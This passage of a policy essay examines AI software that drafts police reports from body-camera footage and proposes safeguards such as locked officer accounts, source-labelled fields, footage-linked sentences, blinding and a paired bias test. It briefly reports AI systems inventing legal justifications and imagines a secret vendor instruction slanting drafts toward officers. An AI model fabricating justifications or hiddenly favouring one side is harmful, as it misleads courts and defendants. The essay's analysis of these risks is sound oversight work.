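Under this rule, the officer speaks or types her account before she can open the footage, the transcript or a draft. The system records the time and locks the account. She can correct it later, but only in an addition that leaves the original unchanged.

Farber (2024) proposes the same order for body-camera footage and calls it "write first, then watch". The Department of Justice says this approach is gaining support for use-of-force reports. Stanley argues that it guards against deliberate lies, a separate concern from honest errors of memory. An officer who watches the recording first learns what the camera missed, so she knows which lies the recording would not expose. Reading a draft first reveals some of the same information.

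The evidence for early recall is fairly good. It helped the witnesses who used ChatCharlie, and it protected officers from picking up their colleagues' errors. But locking the first account matters as much as recording it early. Adams and colleagues report that in the Sydney experiment, students who wrote a statement and then watched their footage changed an average of 15.6 details, compared with 1.3 for students who watched a documentary. Most of the changes added correct details, so the second version is worth having, but a department that keeps only that version loses the original account. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo recommend keeping both and marking each change with its source, such as the exact time in the footage.

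Fresno's officers write 90,000 reports a year. At three minutes each, accounts for all of them would take 4,500 hours. A department could reduce this by requiring accounts only for stops, searches, arrests and uses of force. Officers would also lose credibility, since people trust an officer less when a report conflicts with the footage. Anderson and colleagues suggest educating the public about why honest accounts differ from video.

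The rule fails if the officer says almost nothing, agrees on a story with her partner first, or lies. Adams and colleagues also suggest that recalling an event without help may make people less confident in their memory, and so more open to later suggestion. Unaided recall did not make their students' final statements less accurate, but those students then saw genuine footage, not a draft with mistakes in it.

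### Remembered, recorded and inferred

A report could have separate fields for what the officer remembered, what the recording contains and what somebody concluded. This would help readers tell where a sentence came from, which they otherwise can't do even when the draft is accurate.

According to Fortune (2024), the Oklahoma City sergeant, for example, praised a draft for including the colour of the car the suspects ran from, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing. In an ordinary narrative, readers would assume the sergeant knew the colour. With separate fields, the colour would appear only under "recorded", with the other officer's name, and readers would count one source for it instead of two.

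The third field is for conclusions such as "for officer safety". In the R Street Institute's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras*, Logan Seacrest, a criminal justice researcher at the think tank, says that AI systems have invented legal justifications to fill gaps in tests on police reports. If neither the officer's account nor the recording contains a justification, the software should not write one, and the officer would have to give the reason herself.

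Nobody seems to have tested reports in this format. Its main weakness is that people confuse the sources of their memories. An officer who sorts the facts after reading a draft could put the console under "remembered" in good faith, so the software should fill that field only from her locked account. The format also makes reports repetitive, so a busy prosecutor will want a summary. If the summary drops the labels, most readers will never see them.

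### Sentences linked to the recording

An officer could check a draft much faster if each sentence linked to the few seconds of recording it was based on. Mustafa and Husain attach a start and end time to every event and utterance their system reports, and call this an "evidence anchor". For a ten-minute stop, playing twelve ten-second clips takes two minutes, while playing the whole recording takes ten. A defence lawyer could use the same links to challenge a sentence.

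Current systems place these links only roughly. Mustafa and Husain scored timing by dividing the overlap between the system's interval and the human annotators' interval by the total time the two cover. Their best system averaged 0.44 on the events it matched correctly. Two ten-second intervals with that score would share about six seconds (6.1 / 13.9 ≈ 0.44). An error of four seconds hardly matters for a search that lasts a minute, but in the night stop, the linked clip could include the officer's order and miss the driver's remark.

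A link can also make a false sentence look as if somebody has checked it. If "The driver reached toward the centre console" links to a recording of the officer shouting "He's reaching", a supervisor who clicks on it may be satisfied. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge this risk but did not measure how reviewers behave. Software could check the links automatically, but their automated judge accepted one of the 25 events that people had classed as unsupported. With so few events, the true rate of wrongly accepting unsupported events could be as high as one in five.

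Links don't show what a draft leaves out, either. The software could partly make up for this by listing everything said on the recording that no sentence in the draft links to. If the draft omitted the driver's remark about his licence, the remark would appear on that list.

### Exact words for doubt and disagreement

Instructions to preserve a source's level of certainty only partly worked when researchers tried them on medical and scientific texts. A stricter rule would stop the model from rewriting the important passages. The software would copy hedged statements from the officer's account and disputed speech from the transcript, in quotation marks. An ordinary program could then confirm that every quotation appears word for word in its source.

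The same rule would apply to contradictions. If the officer remembers ordering the driver out before the driver mentioned his licence, but on the recording the driver mentions it first, the report would give both versions without choosing between them.

Westword asks how AI can tell whether a suspect's "yeah" admits an allegation or only acknowledges what the officer is saying. Quoting the "yeah" along with the officer's words before it lets readers judge for themselves, whereas "he admitted it" gives them only the draft's interpretation. Quotation helps less with sarcasm. Westword's example, "Yeah right, I killed him," looks like a confession on paper, so the reader also needs a link to the audio.

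This rule is easy to implement, though it makes reports longer and less tidy. It fails when the transcript is wrong, because quotation marks make readers more likely to believe words nobody said. If the speech recogniser drops "not" from a refusal to be searched, the program will still confirm that the quotation matches the transcript. A report can also mislead with accurate quotations if the model selects only the ones that help the officer.

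### Questions instead of finished prose

Officers tend to leave plausible drafted sentences unedited. Software could avoid this problem by asking questions instead of writing a narrative. It would ask "What did you see of his hands?" and print the officer's answer verbatim. ChatCharlie worked much like this.

Questions also carry risks. In the study of witness statements written with GPT-4, a participant's account became more definite after a neutral question from the model. A question generated from the transcript, such as "What did the passenger say about a knife?", can also reveal a remark the officer never heard. The safer design is to ask everybody the same fixed questions first, lock the answers, and only then ask questions based on the transcript. The software must accept "I didn't see" as a complete answer.

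The main drawback is that officers would have to go back to composing most of the report themselves. KSL's *Police officers are starting to use AI chatbots to write crime reports* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, who argues that officers joined to do police work and that data entry is "a tedious part of the job that they hate". Speaking the answers aloud would remove some of the tedium. The randomised trial in Manchester found no time saving from finished drafts, so officers may lose less than they expect.

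### Hiding the user's role from the model

Removing the labels that identified the user made models much less biased in the experiment with 60 disputes. For a police report, the software could rename the people in the transcript "Speaker A" and "Speaker B" and ask the model to list the events in the third person. An ordinary program would then put the names back.

Even with the disguise, the model could easily identify the police officer as the person who asks for a driver's licence. If it favours the police in general, it could still do so. But the software can hide from the model which person it is writing for. If an officer and an investigator handling the driver's complaint both asked for a list of events, they should get the same one.

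Blinding takes a little computing and no police time, so a vendor has little reason not to try it. But the software puts the names back in the wrong places if the speaker labels are wrong, as they often were on the British footage. Until someone tests blinding on police transcripts, a department should treat it as an extra precaution and not as a replacement for the officer's own account.

### No drafts for force or serious charges

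Police departments set different limits on when officers can use the software. Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports* reported that Oklahoma City used Draft One only for minor incidents without arrests, while officers in Lafayette, Indiana, could use it "on any kind of case". Fresno restricted its pilot to misdemeanours, according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*. These limits may not last. Stanley quotes Axon executives who said that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" on felonies and arrests, and that most were using the software for all incidents.

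The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends a phased deployment. A department would begin with reports where errors are less likely or less harmful, such as traffic incidents, and perhaps with a small group of officers who are comfortable with the technology. It would fix any problems before the next phase. The Carnegie Mellon project behind the memo found that error rates varied with the product and the type of report, which is a good reason to test each type separately.

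However, the seriousness of the charge is a poor guide to how much damage a bad draft can do. Serious cases have more at stake, but Stanley notes that they usually also have more evidence besides the report. A limit based on charges alone would still allow AI drafts in many of the cases that nobody examines closely, and it would not cover the night stop.

A better rule would bar the software from writing a narrative whenever an officer used force, searched someone or made an arrest, whatever the charge. Officers would lose its help with some of their longest reports. They could also get around the rule by not recording that they used force. Software could search the transcript for phrases such as "hands behind your back", but it would miss force that nobody mentioned.

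### No drafts at all

Stanley bases the case for prohibition partly on the arguments about evidence, memory and the discipline of writing. Stanley adds that the models make errors and absorb biases that officers will not always catch, and that defendants can't examine evidence from a system whose instructions are secret. A system could contain an instruction not to portray the officer as violating the Constitution, and no one outside the company would know.

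Stanley concludes that the technology is "too new, too untested, too unreliable, too opaque, and too biased". In 2026 the ACLU also cited the criminologist Ian Adams, who said that "not a single independent evaluation" supported what vendors were telling police departments.

Some prosecutors have reached the same conclusion. Hennepin County, Minnesota, was refusing all AI-generated reports, according to MPR News' *An AI tool is generating police reports for some Minnesota departments* (2025). EFF (2024) quotes a deputy prosecutor in King County, Washington, who warned that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review".

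The Federation of American Scientists memo describes both the risks and the benefits as "poorly understood". It proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Department of Justice, develop a method for measuring whether drafts are accurate and complete, then test every product and every major update. Police departments would get the results, as they already can with federal tests of facial recognition. Each department would then write its own plan covering training, disclosure, the data it keeps, and whether officers may see AI text before they write their own observations. The memo does not call for federal mandates, but it says departments should forbid public chatbots. It also says that departments that refuse all AI tools give up the chance of real savings.

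Police who favour the software mostly say it saves time. Matt Rabe, a police inspector in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, told a reporter that it was "the next big thing in policing". Fresno's deputy chief, Rob Beckwith, called a draft "nothing more than a template", which is misleading because a draft, unlike a template, describes what happened. The police in Frederick, Colorado, told Westword that officers thoroughly review and edit every draft, but the experiments on review give some reason to doubt that this is enough. Ron Wiles, who directs Michigan's association of police chiefs, was more cautious and told Daily Press that the idea had "a lot of pitfalls".

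Participants in a British workshop organized by Jorgensen and colleagues rejected outright only three of the 13 uses of police AI they considered. This suggests that opposition to police AI in general is not widespread, even among people concerned about racial bias. But the participants kept asking whether each tool worked and who would benefit, and vendors of drafting software have not yet answered those questions well.

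The best argument for a ban is that police would lose little by it, as long as no independent trial shows that drafts save them time. The argument about memory supports a narrower ban, on showing officers a machine's version of events before they give their own. That would still allow the dictated accounts Stanley suggested.

A total ban would also be hard to enforce, because any officer with a phone can use a chatbot. An approved tool that only transcribes her words would give her less reason to use one. Until a product passes independent tests, it seems reasonable to allow transcription tools but not narratives drafted from recordings.

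### A paired test for buyers and regulators

A buyer can't read Axon's instructions to the model but can compare the drafts it produces, for example with and without the officer's spoken commentary. Mike Collier, the assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, told Daily Press that officers there now say their observations aloud for the camera, and that this makes reports more accurate. The commentary may also make reports more favourable to the officer.

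The test would work like this:

1. The tester collects recordings of stops, preferably one per officer, so that a few talkative officers don't dominate the result.
2. Two people mark every remark in which an officer describes or interprets events, such as "He's reaching" or "I can smell alcohol". They leave her questions and orders alone.
3. The software drafts each stop twice with the same settings, once from the full recording and once with the marked remarks removed.
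4. Raters see the two drafts in random order, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that favours the officer more. They can also answer "no difference".

Only the pairs that differ count. If commentary had no effect on the slant, each version would win about half of them. Suppose the version with commentary actually wins 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that tilt at the 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs about 194 differing pairs:

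n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With 194 pairs, the tilt would be statistically significant if one version won about 111 of them. If raters saw a difference in only half the pairs, the tester would need 388 recordings. Detecting a smaller tilt would require far more recordings.

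| True split | Differing pairs needed | Recordings needed if half the pairs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | 94 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 388 |
| 55:45 | 783 | 1,566 |

A tilt towards the officer would not prove that the software is biased, because her commentary contains evidence. If she says that she smells alcohol, a draft that includes the remark should favour her more than one that omits it. Raters should also mark whether the draft attributes the remark to her or states it as fact. They should accept "I said that he was reaching" but mark "he reached" as a failure. Staged stops with a hidden camera would show which of the added facts were true.

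Random variation can make the effect look smaller than it is. If half of the differing pairs differ only by chance and split evenly, a 70:30 tilt in the rest will look like 60:40 overall (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6). Generating two drafts from identical input for some recordings would show how much the drafts vary by chance.

A biased product could also pass. The secret instruction that Stanley imagines would slant both drafts equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. The tester would have to check a sample of drafts against the recordings to find this kind of slant.

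The choice of raters also affects the results. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) reports how 27 people rated the respectfulness of officers and drivers in Los Angeles traffic stops. Ratings differed between people who had worked in law enforcement, people who had been arrested or imprisoned, and people with neither experience. Age, gender and race had no significant effect. Only five raters had police experience and only two had been arrested or imprisoned, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a panel of retired sergeants might not notice a slant that a defence lawyer would. The panel should include people with different experiences of policing, and the tester should publish each group's results along with how often raters agreed before discussing their answers.

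Few departments could run this test themselves, because about three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. A state regulator or the proposed federal programme could collect the recordings once and reuse them for each product and update, as long as vendors never got copies to train on.

### The night stop under these rules

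The officer in the night stop handcuffed the driver, so the software would not write a narrative. It would take her account, ask fixed questions, transcribe the recording and put the pieces side by side. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered | "He leaned to his right. I thought he was going for the console." | Officer's spoken account, locked at 22:50 |
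| Remembered | "I think I'd told him to get out before he said anything about a licence." | Same account |
| Remembered | "I didn't get a clear look at his hands. I was watching his face." | Answer to "What did you see of his hands?", locked at 22:52 |
| Recorded | The officer says "He's reaching" while the driver says "I'm getting my licence." | Recording, 02:14 to 02:16 |
| Recorded | The officer orders the driver out of the car. | Recording, 02:18 |
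| Inferred | The driver was reaching toward the console. | Officer's conclusion from the lean |
| Conflict | The officer remembers her order coming first. On the recording, the driver's remark comes first. | Her account and the recording |
| Added later | "I don't remember hearing him say that." | Officer, after watching the footage, 23:20 |
| Partner | "I saw him lean. I couldn't see his hands from behind the car." | Partner's account, locked at 22:55, before the two spoke |

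This is harder to read than the invented draft from the same stop, and it took the officer some effort to produce. But it contains her perception of the movement, which the recording could not supply, and shows that she described it before she knew what the microphone had picked up. The partner's account supports only the lean. The driver's lawyer can see at once that the driver explained himself before the officer ordered him out.

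The record may also protect the officer if another camera later shows the driver's hand on his wallet, because she never stated as fact that he reached for the console. The lock would also preserve a lie, and nobody can tell from the table whether she really failed to hear him. A judge would still have to decide whether a lean toward a place where people keep both licences and weapons justified handcuffs.
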